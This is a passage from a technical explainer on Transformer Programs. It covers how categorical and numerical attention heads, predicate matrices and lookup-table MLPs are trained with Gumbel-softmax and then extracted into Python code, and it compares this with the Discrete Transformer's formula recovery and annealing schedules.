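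Extraction produces the most likely program, but at this stage training has rarely run that program as a whole. The temperature does not change the 6%, because it does not affect which option wins. Larger models need much more confident choices for samples to match the most likely setting often. The categorical heads in the best model for reversing a string make 132 choices in total. If the most likely option in each choice has a probability of 0.9, a sample matches the most likely setting about once in a million draws. At 0.99, it matches about 27% of the time.

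Some deviations don't change the output. The letter-and-number model only has to answer at letters, so six of the ten predicate rows in its second head, those for digits and special symbols, don't affect the loss. Leaving out those rows raises the 6% to 12%.

Deviations matter most when one choice is useful only in combination with another. In this model, for example, the second head can find the right number only if the first head has copied the preceding token. In a simplified case, the loss is 0 if both choices are right and 1 otherwise. If their probabilities of being right are p₁ and p₂, the expected loss is 1 − p₁p₂, and raising the score of the right option for the first choice reduces that loss at a rate of p₁(1 − p₁)p₂. When the second choice is right only 10% of the time, the training signal for the first is a tenth as strong as it would be if the second were always right, but the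 sampling noise does not shrink in proportion.

### What researchers have measured

Friedman and colleagues report the accuracy of their trained programs but not the bias or variance of the gradients used to train them. Lee and colleagues compare accuracy between seeds and between the soft model and the extracted program. Noisy gradients could contribute to both differences, but seeds also change the initial scores, and an extracted program can fail because the soft model relied on blends. Lai-Dang and colleagues offer another explanation for poor programs, arguing that training with Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck in local optima, settings that no small change improves. This can happen even with exact gradients, so accuracy figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the effect of local optima from that of noisy gradients.

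In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) directly measured the spread and bias of gradient estimates in small variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a code and reconstruct it. They froze the network and a batch of data, then estimated the gradient for each of 1,024 random draws of the discrete code. The standard deviation of the estimates was 2.7 for a straight-through estimator without Gumbel noise and 7.4 for ReinMax, an estimator designed to have less bias. They measured bias by comparing the average of the 1,024 estimates with the exact gradient.

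The variance part of this test would work on a Transformer Program unchanged. A researcher could save the model at several temperatures, hold the batch fixed and redraw only the noise in the gates and predicate rows, which would give V_choices almost directly. Measuring the bias is harder because the exact gradient requires the loss of every setting. This would be feasible for a model with one categorical head, two input variables and three values per variable, which has 216 settings.

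## Attention driven by a learned matching rule

Read gates determine which variables a head uses, but the head also needs a rule for choosing which position to copy from. In a categorical attention head, this rule is the predicate matrix, a k-by-k table of zeros and ones with one row per query value and one column per key value. At every position, the head reads a query, uses the table to compare it with the keys, selects one position, and copies one value from it into the head's own block of the residual stream.

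### From the predicate matrix to a grid of matches

Friedman and colleagues write the comparison as

S = xW_Q · W_predicate · (xW_K)ᵀ

Each row of xW_Q is the one-hot query at one position. Multiplying it by W_predicate picks out the matrix's row for that query value. Suppose the values are a, b and c, and the row for b is (1, 0, 0). A position with query b then gives

(0, 1, 0) · W_predicate = (1, 0, 0)

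The dot product of this result with a key is 1 if the key is a, and 0 if it is b or c. A query of b therefore matches every position whose key is a. The full product S has one row and one column per position, like the grid that select returns in RASP.

In an ordinary head, the matrix between the two copies of x is W_QW_Kᵀ, which is dense, so the head can compare any part of the residual stream with any other. In a Transformer Program, the corresponding product W_Q · W_predicate · W_Kᵀ is zero except for one block, which holds the predicate matrix.

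Every row of the predicate matrix contains exactly one 1, so each query value has a single target among the key values. Friedman and colleagues call this a one-to-one mapping, although several query values may share a target and some key values may not be targets at all. A row can't be empty, so a query value matches nothing only if its target does not occur in the sequence. In one of their learned counting heads, for example, the start-of-sequence marker has the padding symbol as its target.

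In the extracted Python, the rows become branches of an if-statement, with one branch for each distinct target. Even a simple rule can take many branches. Positions are separate categories, so "attend to the preceding position" can't be written as a general rule. The row for 5 must have target 4, the row for 6 must have target 5, and so on. In a program for the two-bracket task with 16 positions, a head with this rule needs 15 branches. A later head in the same program needs only two, because 15 of its 16 rows have the same target.

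A head must also learn each row separately, so learning to look back one step from position 5 does not teach it to do the same from position 6. Position rules are still common. In the three-layer programs that Friedman and colleagues surveyed, 79% of the categorical heads in the first layer read position as their query, and 83% read it as their key.

### Selecting exactly one position

A row of S can contain several 1s or none, but the head has to copy from exactly one position, since an average of two categories is not a category. The hard model takes the position with the highest score. Friedman and colleagues adjust the scores in two ways so that a single position nearly always scores highest.

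The first adjustment handles queries with no match. It changes only the score of the first position:

S̄ᵢ,₁ = Sᵢ,₁ + (1 − maxⱼ Sᵢ,ⱼ)

If any key matches, the maximum is 1 and the added term is zero. If none matches, the first position gets a score of 1 and is selected. The first token is a start marker in their algorithmic tasks, so a head that copies tokens returns this marker when no key matches.

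The second adjustment favours nearby matches. It multiplies each score by a weight that falls from 1 at distance 1 to 1/N at distance N, where N is the sequence length. If the weight falls linearly, it is (N − d + 1)/N at distance d. A position's weight for itself is also 1/N. Two positions are at most N − 1 apart, so any other match scores higher than the position itself.

The fallback has to use the scores from before the distance weights are applied. Otherwise, a single distant match with a weight of 0.4 would leave 0.6 for the first position, which would then win despite the match. Two matches at the same distance, one on each side, still have equal scores after both adjustments, so the choice between them depends on how the code orders positions. This can't happen under a causal mask, which hides all later positions.

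A head from a learned sorting program shows these rules at work. It reads the position as its query and the token as both key and value. Its predicate matrix gives position 0 the target 3, positions 1 and 2 the target 1, positions 3 to 6 the target 4, and position 7 the target 0. On the input 4121, with a start and an end marker, N is 6 and the head computes the following, assuming linear weights:

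| Position | Token | Target | Matching positions (weight) | Selected | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 3 | none | 0 | start |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 (1), 4 (4/6) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 (1/6), 4 (5/6) | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 (5/6) | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 (4/6) | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | end | 4 | 1 (3/6) | 1 | 4 |

Position 0 has no match, so it falls back to the start marker. Position 2 holds a 1, but the head copies the 1 from position 4 because a position attends to itself only when nothing else matches. Copying from either position gives the same output here, because when a head reads the same variable as key and value, all matches hold the same value. The output therefore only indicates whether the target occurs in the sequence. For early positions, this head in effect checks whether the sequence contains a 1, and for later positions, whether it contains a 4.

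The sorted answer is 1124, so the copied values are right at positions 1, 2 and 4 but wrong at position 3. The classifier has to combine the copied values with the outputs of other heads.

### Two relaxations in sequence

During training, the predicate matrix has k trainable scores for each row, and a Gumbel-softmax turns them into a soft row. The comparison then gives fractional scores instead of zeros and ones. A further Gumbel-softmax turns those into weights over positions:

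Aᵢ = Gumbel-Softmax(Sᵢ)

Suppose the soft row for b is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the keys at three positions are a, c and b. A position with query b then has scores of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Leaving out the noise, the fallback and the distance weights, a softmax over these scores gives:

```
temperature    position 1    position 2    position 3
1                 0.46          0.25          0.28
0.1               0.991         0.002         0.007
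```

At a temperature of 1, the row puts 70% of its weight on a, but the head gives less than half of its attention to the position that holds a. The head then writes a blend of three values into its block. If the gates are still soft, the query, key and values are blends too.

The fallback also becomes gradual if training uses the same formula. A best match of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the first position's score. At the start of training, when all k = 10 targets have similar weights, every key scores about 0.1 and the first position gains about 0.9. An untrained head would therefore attend slightly more to the start marker.

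Stacking the relaxations weakens the gradient at low temperatures. The simplest case has two key values, each at one position. If the soft row gives them weights r and 1 − r, the scores are also r and 1 − r, and the first position receives the attention weight A₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−(2r − 1)/τ)). By the chain rule, the slope of A₁ with respect to the row's first trainable score ψ₁ is

∂A₁/∂ψ₁ = [2A₁(1 − A₁)/τ] × [r(1 − r)/τ]

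The right-hand bracket is the slope of the row, and the left-hand bracket is the effect of the softmax over positions. If the row's first score, with its noise, is 1 higher than the second, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Slope of the row weight | Slope of the attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.0000004 |

The second softmax roughly halves the slope at τ = 1 and divides it by about 1,100 at τ = 0.1. This calculation omits noise on the positions, which would sometimes bring the two attention weights closer together and increase the slope. Even so, the gradient that corrects a predicate row late in training still has to pass through two nearly saturated functions, which may contribute to the difficulty Friedman and colleagues observed in training attention.

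### How much noise reaches the choice of position

Training can overcome the noise in a predicate row by widening the gaps between its trainable scores, but the scores in S never exceed 1. If the formula for Aᵢ means adding standard Gumbel noise directly to S, a single match among eight keys wins with probability

e¹/(e¹ + 7e⁰) = 2.72/9.72 ≈ 28%

Lowering the temperature does not change this probability. Even with a perfect predicate matrix, the head would select a wrong position in 72% of draws. Distance weights would make distant matches even less likely to be selected, since a match with a weight of 0.5 would be selected in only 19% of draws.

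Other ways of applying the noise avoid the problem. PyTorch's documentation describes the input to its Gumbel-softmax function as unnormalized log probabilities, which suggests taking the logarithm of S first. Non-matches then have a score of log 0, or minus infinity, and can never win. Another option is to divide S by the temperature before adding the noise. With one match at full weight among eight keys, the match wins this often:

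| How the noise enters | τ = 3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (S + noise)/τ | 28% | 28% |
| (log S + noise)/τ | 100% | 100% |
| S/τ + noise | 17% | 99.97% |

Some randomness remains with the logarithm, because it makes each position's chance of being chosen proportional to its score. If two matches have scores of 1 and 4/6, the nearer one is chosen in 60% of draws, whereas the hard model would always choose it.

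The paper doesn't settle this question, because Friedman and colleagues give the formula with S as its input and mention neither a logarithm nor a scaling factor. Their accuracy figures can't settle it either, because extraction removes the noise and takes the top-scoring position. Anyone who wants to reproduce the training or measure how noisy its gradients are has to check how the attention module in the released code treats S before sampling.

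### Tracing the program for a1b2b2a

In the two-head model for alternating letters and numbers, the first head copies the preceding token and the second looks for a stored copy of the current one. In the second head's predicate matrix, each letter's target is the same letter, so the row for a becomes

```
if token in {"a"}:
    return attn_1_output == "a"
```

The model must answer at every letter, giving the number that followed the letter earlier or "unk" (unknown) if the letter is new. With a start marker in front, a1b2b2a produces these values:

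| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head's output | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Second head's output at letters | | start | | start | | 2 | | 1 |
| Correct answer | | unk | | unk | | 2 | | 1 |

At position 7, the second head finds the "a" stored at position 2 and returns the "1" there. The letters at positions 1 and 3 are new, so nothing matches and the fallback returns the start marker. The classifier can translate this marker into "unk", so the model needs no separate component to detect new letters.

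This solution requires the causal mask. The first b is at position 3, and the nearest stored b is at position 4. Without the mask, the second head would select position 4 and return 2, although the correct answer is "unk". Tie-breaking between earlier occurrences of a letter does not affect the answer, because within one sequence a letter is always followed by the same number.

If training added noise directly to S, this circuit would rarely run correctly. At position 2, the first head must pick the right one of three visible positions, which it would do in 58% of draws. At position 7, the second head must pick the right one of eight positions with a weight of 0.5, which it would do in at most 19% of draws. Both choices would be right in at most 11% of draws, even if all gates and predicate rows were already correct.

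The learned program reached perfect accuracy on held-out sequences. Lai-Dang and colleagues also got 100% when they trained the original method and their own version on the same task. The original method's program had 107 lines, and theirs had 101.

Interpretability researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head, and it also appears in ordinary transformers without these constraints. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovered a program from a standard transformer that had learned to copy strings of distinct tokens. The program's first attention operation labels each position with the preceding symbol, and its second finds the position whose label matches the current symbol. A model trained to copy backwards yielded a corresponding "anti-induction" program.

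### Many settings for the same solution

In the extracted program, the first head's row for position 9 looks like a mistake. The head should copy from position 8, but the row gives position 0 as the target. Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues point out this exception in *Reproduction Blog*. It does no harm because position 9 is the last one in the training sequences, so no later letter can use what the head stores there.

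Other rows are equally free, so many of the model's 2.16 × 10²² settings amount to the same program. We can estimate how many implement the solution above by fixing the gates and assuming the classifier doesn't use the first head's output.

In the first head, the rows for positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 must point to the preceding letter. The remaining rows only have to avoid storing a letter that a later query could match. At position 0, only the position itself is visible, so all ten targets lead to the start marker. At position 1, nine targets are safe, because the mask hides every later position and the head falls back to the start. The same reasoning gives at least 8, 7, 6 and 5 safe targets at positions 3, 5, 7 and 9. Multiplying these numbers gives

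10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 151,200

In the second head, the six rows that don't affect the loss can take 10⁶ combinations of values, which brings the total to about 1.5 × 10¹¹ equivalent settings. This is a lower bound, since other gate settings might also solve the task.

Despite this redundancy, only about one setting in 140 billion implements the solution, so random search would still be hopeless. The free rows also make the code harder to read. Training does not favor one harmless target over another, but the Python code shows them all in the same form as the rows that matter. A reader has to work out which query values occur and where their results go before treating a branch as part of the algorithm.

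On an easier task, the learned rule can be almost exactly what a person would write. Sochirca and colleagues trained a one-layer model to shift a string one place to the left, turning abcd into bcda, and it reached 100% accuracy. In one of its two categorical heads, each position's target is the next position, except that the last position's target is position 1 and the start marker's target is itself. The other head only separates the start marker from the rest, which this task hardly requires.

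### Looser matching rules

A single target per row makes some simple comparisons awkward. RASP programs for sorting often use "less than", where a query of n matches every key below n. The following two matrices, for the values 0 to 3, show the difference. Rows stand for queries and columns for keys:

```
n matches n − 1      n matches all keys below n
0 0 0 1              0 0 0 0
1 0 0 0              1 0 0 0
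0 1 0 0              1 1 0 0
0 0 1 0              1 1 1 0
```

The left-hand matrix has one target per row, so it matches only one of the smaller values. With ten possible values, a model would need nine such heads to count all the smaller ones, with targets n − 1, n − 2 and so on, and would then have to add their results. The top row also needs a target, here 3, even though no value is smaller than 0. That target would produce false matches unless the model reserved an unused value for this purpose.

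Comparing the order of positions is difficult for the same reason. Lee and colleagues note that the matching rule can test equality but cannot directly determine whether position i comes before position j. The most-frequent task requires this comparison because ties are broken in favor of the value that appears first. Their hand-written solution handles the ordering with a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V for sequence length N and vocabulary size V. For eight positions and six symbols, N^V is about 262,000. A causal mask helps only partly, because it restricts a head to earlier positions but does not compare two positions stored as variables.

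Friedman and colleagues considered letting a row of the matrix contain several 1s. Each entry would have its own Gumbel-sigmoid, a relaxed and noisy choice between 0 and 1, instead of sharing a softmax with the rest of its row. One head could then represent "less than" directly. In preliminary experiments, models with these matrices performed about as well as the originals but were harder to understand. The paper gives no accuracy figures for them.

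They also discussed score-based attention, which Weiss and colleagues had proposed as an extension of RASP. A predicate still determines which keys match, but a second function scores each query-key pair, and the head selects the match with the highest score. A head could then choose the largest matching value instead of the nearest one.

The paper gives the example of a construction for balanced brackets, in which each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own nesting depth, using the key's position as the score. Under a causal mask, the existing preference for nearby matches already selects that bracket, so this example would need score-based attention only if the distance weights were missing. Score-based attention adds more when the right choice depends on something other than distance.

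Both extensions lengthen the description of a head. With ten possible key values, the number of options for each query value grows as follows:

| Matching rule | What the code must state for each query value | Options |
|---|---|---|
| One target | one key value | 10 |
| Several targets | a set of key values | 1,024 |
| Score-based, without ties | an order of all key values | 3,628,800 |

The last row is for the case where every key value can match, so attention depends only on the score. Looser rules also make it harder to explain what a head does on a particular input. With one target per row, if position i attends to position j, then j is the closest match. With score-based attention, it also means that no other matching position had a higher score, so a reader has to check the keys in the rest of the sequence.

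Friedman and colleagues did not add score-based attention to their models, though Lai-Dang and colleagues later blended it with categorical attention. The experiments with several targets per row suggest that the heads' inability to express "less than" was not the main limit on accuracy in the tasks tested. But allowing several targets raises the number of possible matrices per head from 10¹⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) when k is 10. Accuracy may have stayed similar because harder training offset the benefit of more expressive heads.

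## Lookup tables and counting heads

Categorical attention can only copy values between positions. It can't combine two variables at the same position or count how many positions matched. Transformer Programs use lookup-table MLPs to combine variables and numerical attention heads to count matches.

### A small network that becomes a table

In a lookup-table MLP, two read gates pick two variables at one position. An ordinary neural network with one hidden layer converts them into k scores, and an argmax keeps the highest. Friedman and colleagues write this as

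z = One-hot(argmax f(xW_in))

Here xW_in holds the two selected variables and f is the inner network. The output z is a new categorical variable with k possible values.

The gates must become discrete, and the argmax needs a relaxation during training, but the weights of f can remain arbitrary real numbers. In the hard model, each of f's two inputs is one of k one-hot vectors, so f can receive only k² different pairs. Extraction runs f on every pair and records the highest-scoring category in a table. This table describes the component exactly, so the weights can be discarded.

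The inner network also lets gradient descent search a very large space smoothly. With k = 8, a table has 64 entries, so there are 8⁶⁴ (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) possible tables, compared with about 17 million possible predicate matrices. A model could learn separate scores for each entry, but then training on an example with one pair of values would not change the scores for other pairs. In f, the entries share weights. For one-hot inputs, each hidden unit applies its activation function to a + b, where a depends only on the first variable's value and b only on the second's. Changing a therefore affects all k pairs that contain that first value.

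Training can find useful tables this way. In one experiment on reversing strings, Friedman and colleagues set the gates and attention rules by hand but started the inner network from random weights. The network had to learn to subtract a position from the string's length. Two of three runs reached 99.9% accuracy, and the third reached 80.8%.

A third input would multiply the number of entries in the table by k, from 64 to 512 with k = 8, and from 4,096 to 262,144 with k = 64, the cardinality that Friedman and colleagues use for text classification. They give every MLP two inputs, so a function of three variables has to pass through at least two tables, and the first must compress two variables into k categories.

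Even tables with two inputs make long programs. The extraction code shortens them by returning the most common output as a default and listing only the exceptions. If both gates read the same variable, the table needs only k entries. These and other simplifications, such as removing unreachable branches, cut the best Dyck-2 program from 5,406 lines to 733.

### Flagging mismatched brackets

Part of a learned program for Dyck-2, the task with two bracket types, shows how a table works with attention. A prefix becomes invalid if, for example, an opening bracket is immediately followed by a closing bracket of the other type.

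In the first layer, an attention head copies the preceding token to each position. An MLP in the same layer reads this copy and the current token. With k = 16, its table has 256 entries, but after the start marker only 20 pairs can occur: four current brackets, each preceded by one of four brackets or the marker. The table sorts the pairs into four categories, as in these examples:

| Preceding token | Current token | Output |
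|---|---|---|
| ( | } | 13 |
| { | ) | 13 |
| ( | ) | 0 |
| ) | ) | 4 |

The number 13 works as a flag only because a head in the second layer attends to it. That head uses the position as its query and the table's output as both key and value, and 15 of its 16 predicate rows have 13 as their target. The flag therefore spreads to later positions, which is necessary because an invalid prefix can never become valid again.

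In the string `(}()`, the second bracket creates the flag, 13. The final pair, `()`, looks valid on its own, but the second-layer head attends to the earlier flag and copies it to the last position, so the classifier can label the whole string invalid. Position 3 is the exception because its row has 4 as the target. This head does not attend to the flag there, so the program needs other components to handle that position.

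The circuit also can't detect mismatches between brackets that are not neighbours. In ({}}, the last bracket is wrong, but the table receives the pair }}, which also ends the valid string {{}}. Other parts of the program have to handle such cases.

### Adding up matches instead of copying one

A histogram requires a count at each position. A categorical head can find another copy of the current token, but it copies one value whether there are two matches or seven. Averaging doesn't help directly either, because the average of any number of ones is 1.

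Ordinary transformers can get around this with a feed-forward layer. If a head attends equally to the start marker and to n matching tokens, the marker receives 1/(n + 1) of the attention, and the feed-forward layer can convert this fraction into n. Lindner and colleagues compile RASP's selector_width operation into an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, while Friedman and colleagues build the operation into a single head.

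A numerical attention head has the same query gate, key gate and predicate matrix as a categorical head, and they produce the same grid S of matches. But its value gate reads a numerical variable v, and the head adds up v over all the matches:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ vⱼ

If nothing matches, the output is zero. In the first layer, the only numerical variable is "ones", which equals 1 at every position, so the sum is a count. On the input [1, 5, 1, 2], a head that matches each token with itself gives:

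```
query     keys: 1  5  1  2      sum
  1             1  0  1  0       2
  5             0  1  0  0       1
  1             1  0  1  0       2
  2             0  0  0  1       1
```

The result is the histogram, [2, 1, 2, 1]. A later version of the method also adds position information to numerical attention.

During training, the predicate rows are soft, so the counts are fractional. Suppose the row for each value puts 0.8 on that value and 0.05 on each of four others. The count for the token 1 is then 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.8 + 0.05 = 1.7 instead of 2. Later components must work with 1.7 during training and 2 in the extracted program.

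A numerical head should also be easier to train at low temperatures, because it has no softmax over positions. For example, if a predicate row puts weights r and 1 − r on two key values, and the first value occurs three times and the second once, the head outputs 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r. The slope of this output with respect to the row's first score is 2r(1 − r)/τ, which is about 0.0009 for a score gap of 1 and τ = 0.1. In the earlier example of a categorical head with the same gap and temperature, the attention weight had a slope of only 0.0000004.

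### From counts to answers

The classifier can use a count n directly by multiplying it by a separate weight for each answer label. If label c scores cn − c²/2, the label equal to the count always scores highest. For example, when the count is 2, labels 1, 2 and 3 score 1.5, 2 and 1.5. The constant −c²/2 can come from the classifier's weight on the "ones" variable.

A correct count doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Lee and colleagues found a histogram program that counts seven copies of the token 4 correctly but answers 6. Its training data contained no example with the answer 7, so the classifier had no label for 7.

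Heads can't use a count as a query or key, because those must be categorical. If a program needs to compare counts, an MLP with numerical inputs first has to convert them into categories. Double histogram requires such a comparison, since it asks how many distinct tokens occur equally often. The following construction solves it in two layers:

1. A numerical head counts each token, and an MLP converts the count c into a category.
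2. In the next layer, a numerical head counts the positions in the same category, and an MLP divides this total by c.

For [1, 5, 1, 2], the first layer gives counts of 2, 1, 2, 1. Each count appears at two positions, so the second head returns 2 everywhere. Dividing by c gives the correct output, 1, 2, 1, 2. The division is necessary because a token that occurs c times contributes c positions to the total. The RASP program by Weiss and colleagues avoids division by counting only the first occurrence of each token.

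Friedman and colleagues show part of a learned double-histogram program that works less directly. A numerical head counts how often each token appears, but the MLP after it returns only 4 for a count of 0 or 1 and 0 for any higher count. The classifier treats a 0 as evidence for an answer of 1 or 2. This is a reasonable guess for short inputs, because if one token appears many times, there is little room for others to appear equally often.

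### Keeping the tables finite

An MLP with numerical inputs can become a lookup table only if those inputs can take a limited number of values. Numerical attention guarantees this in the hard model. Every match is 0 or 1 and "ones" is always 1, so each sum is a whole number. With at most N positions, a first-layer count is between 0 and N.

A second-layer numerical head can use first-layer counts as its values. It adds at most N numbers, each no larger than N, so its output lies between 0 and N². By the same reasoning, sums in the third layer can reach N³. These bounds determine the size of a table with two numerical inputs:

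| Inputs | Largest value | Entries if N = 8 | Entries if N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two first-layer counts | N | 81 | 289 |
| Two sums of counts | N² | 4,225 | 66,049 |
| Two third-layer sums | N³ | 263,169 | 16,785,409 |

Programs can reach the N² bound. In a retrained histogram program that Lee and colleagues examined, an input of seven 4s produces a count of 7 at each of the seven positions, and a later head adds these counts to get 49. The classifier's weights on the original count favour label 6 over label 7, but its weights on the sum reverse the order, so the program correctly returns 7.

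A table built from the bounds covers every value that can occur, but it also has entries for many other numbers that never do. If a head adds up the counts of matching tokens, as in this example, its output is always the square of a count.

Friedman and colleagues considered letting models learn arbitrary numerical inputs in place of the constant 1. The sums could then take many more values, which might make it impossible to list all the inputs to an MLP.

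### What happens without numerical variables

To test how much the numerical components matter, Friedman and colleagues retrained models in which all heads and MLPs were categorical. They again searched over model sizes and reported the best program for each task:

| Task | Token accuracy with numerical variables | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.0% | 83.20% |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 55.89% |
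| Most-frequent | 75.69% | 64.13% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.75% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 99.99% |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30% | 99.43% |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09% | 99.17% |

Performance dropped sharply on the three tasks that depend most on counting and barely changed on the other four. On histogram, the categorical model did worse than the best model with numerical variables, even though it was much larger. It had three layers of eight heads and four MLPs, compared with one layer of four heads and two MLPs.

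A model of that larger size could still solve histogram exactly. Eight first-layer heads could each copy the token from one fixed position, and eight MLPs, spread over the first two layers, could each compare one of these tokens with the current one. The classifier could add up the eight results, using the same scoring rule as for a count. If a position doesn't exist, the head falls back to the start marker, which never equals an ordinary token. The drop to 83.2% is therefore due to training rather than a limit on what the model could represent.

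This is the effect of an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. With numerical attention, training only has to set one head's gates and predicate rows and the classifier's weights. Without it, training has to coordinate eight heads and eight tables, each of limited use until most of the others work. Standard transformers generally outperform Transformer Programs, and Friedman and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why the histogram tasks were exceptions.

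More surprisingly, the categorical models did just as well on the bracket tasks, although the natural way to check brackets is to count those still open. At the 16-token limit, combinations of local rules, such as the mismatch circuit above, may be enough for high token accuracy. A built-in counting operation therefore helps when the required output is close to a count, but high accuracy on a task that people solve by counting doesn't mean that the program counts.

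### A transformer that stores only numbers

Every variable in Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer is a single real number, so a read gate selects one number instead of a block of coordinates.

Its attention heads copy numbers but do not add them up. Zhang and colleagues also call them "numerical attention", but each head works like a pointer to one earlier or current position. It calculates where to point in three steps:

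1. Two gates select one number as the query and one as the key.
2. The head converts each number into a vector by interpolation. The model learns a vector for each of several fixed points on the number line, and a value 30% of the way between two points gets 70% of the first vector and 30% of the second.
3. The head takes dot products of queries and keys, adds a learned bias for the distance between positions, and selects one position with a relaxed argmax.

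The head then copies a number from that position unchanged. All arithmetic takes place in sub-MLPs, small networks that each read two numbers and return one. They have no argmax at the end, so their outputs can be any real number. The model's answer is a final weighted sum of all variables, and training minimizes its squared error.

This design can compute running totals without a counting head when earlier answers are part of the input. For cumulative sums, the model reads ten numbers and then produces ten totals one by one. The extracted program adds the next input number to the previous total, so each step needs only two numbers.

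The restriction to two inputs per sub-MLP matters here too. In a small two-layer model, the error on the parity of three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) was 0.469 with two inputs and 0.0000033 with three. Two sub-MLPs in sequence could compute the parity from two inputs each, but training did not find that solution. On cumulative addition modulo 3, however, the error rose from 0.0003 with two inputs to 0.003 with four, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the larger space of possible formulas.

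### Recovering the formulas

Because the inputs are real numbers, extraction can't list all the cases. Zhang and colleagues instead run the trained model on validation data and look for simple descriptions of its parts.

Zhang and colleagues test two hypotheses about each attention head: that it always looks back a fixed number of positions, or that it selects the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They report that the heads that fit neither hypothesis had no meaningful influence on the benchmark results. One such head, in a program for bitwise AND, produced an output that no other component read.

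For each sub-MLP, they collect input-output pairs and use symbolic regression, an automated search, to find a formula that fits them. Starting from the final weighted sum, they then drop variables with very small weights and replace each remaining variable with its formula until the expression depends only on the input.

The task parity_last2 asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If x is the current bit and p the previous one, the extracted code computes, with rounded coefficients:

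```
v = 3.57 * (p - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * v + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * p
```

The second line combines two heads that both copy the previous bit. Multiplying everything out gives approximately 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01. Using unrounded coefficients, Zhang and colleagues simplify the program to x + p − 2xp, which is exactly 0 when the two bits match and exactly 1 when they differ.

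Zhang and colleagues compare their results with MIPS, a method that Michaud, Liao and colleagues developed in *Opening the AI black box* (2024) for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. MIPS converts a trained network into a finite-state machine and then searches for formulas. It solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from this benchmark but excluded those whose rules their formula search could not express.

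The Discrete Transformer's programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also reproduced five tasks with real-valued data, such as an exponential moving average, with errors below 0.01. MIPS can't handle these because it requires discrete states.

The four failures appear to come from training and not from extraction. The extracted programs' errors are close to those of the networks themselves, calculated here as the square root of the average training loss:

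| Task | Program accuracy | Program error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity_last2, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000007 |
| bit_addition | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| balanced_parenthesis | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| div_3 (binary division by 3) | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| magnetic (motion in a magnetic field) | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The architecture may explain some of these failures. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model with pointers and two-input operations may need more layers for longer sequences if it has to combine many positions or carry a state forward. Long division carries forward a remainder, which does not appear directly among the earlier answers.

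### Why the recovered code is not exact

Some parts of the Discrete Transformer can be read directly, including which variable each gate selects and the weights of the final sum. But the descriptions of attention heads and sub-MLPs are inferred from a sample of their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe their programs as close approximations over the relevant inputs, and distinguish this aim from the faithful translation that Transformer Programs provide.

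The program for bitwise AND shows the difference. One of its lines, for input bits x and y, is

```
v = 0.19 * (3.28 * (x - 0.49) / (y - 0.52) - 3.06)
```

The formula in the extracted code gives the values needed to compute AND correctly for all four pairs of bits. But it divides by zero at y = 0.52, where the sub-MLP returns an ordinary number because it only multiplies, adds and applies a simple activation function. Many formulas fit the same four data points, and the formula search returned one with a division that the network doesn't perform.

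## Annealing, extraction and the accuracy lost on the way

The Python code extracted from a Transformer Program's hard model computes exactly what the model does. Accuracy can drop earlier, when hard choices replace the soft ones used in training.

### The training loop

Friedman and colleagues use one recipe for all their algorithmic tasks:

```
set initial gate scores, predicate scores, MLP weights and
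    classifier weights
T = total number of updates            (250 epochs, about 8,000)

for t = 0, 1, ..., T - 1:
    temperature = 3.0 * (0.01 / 3.0) ** (t / T)
    take a batch of 512 examples
    sample every gate and predicate row once, with Gumbel noise
    run the soft network on the whole batch
    loss = average of -log p(correct answer)
    update all scores and weights with Adam, learning rate 0.05

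set every gate and predicate row to its highest-scoring option
replace soft attention with argmax
list the output of every MLP for every possible input
write the result as Python
```

They chose these settings after initial experiments. One run takes 5 to 15 minutes on a single graphics card. For named entity recognition, they use batches of 32 and train for 30 to 100 epochs, but keep the same temperature range.

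The temperature falls geometrically, which means that each update multiplies it by the same factor, here about 0.9993. It halves roughly every 30 epochs. The share of training that has passed when it reaches a value τ is ln(3/τ)/ln(300). A linear schedule between the same endpoints would spend most of training at high temperatures:

| Temperature | Geometric schedule | Epoch (of 250) | Linear schedule |
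|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 48 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 79 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 149 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 250 | 100% |

Lowering τ by equal ratios suits a softmax, because the softmax divides the noisy scores by τ. Going from 3 to 1 sharpens a sample as much as going from 0.03 to 0.01, since both triple the differences between the scores after division. But τ reaches 1 after only about 1,500 updates, and it is below 0.1 for the last 40% of training, when most samples are nearly one-hot and most gradients are close to zero. In one of their experiments, Jang and colleagues found that a fixed temperature of 1 was enough.

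### From scores to a program

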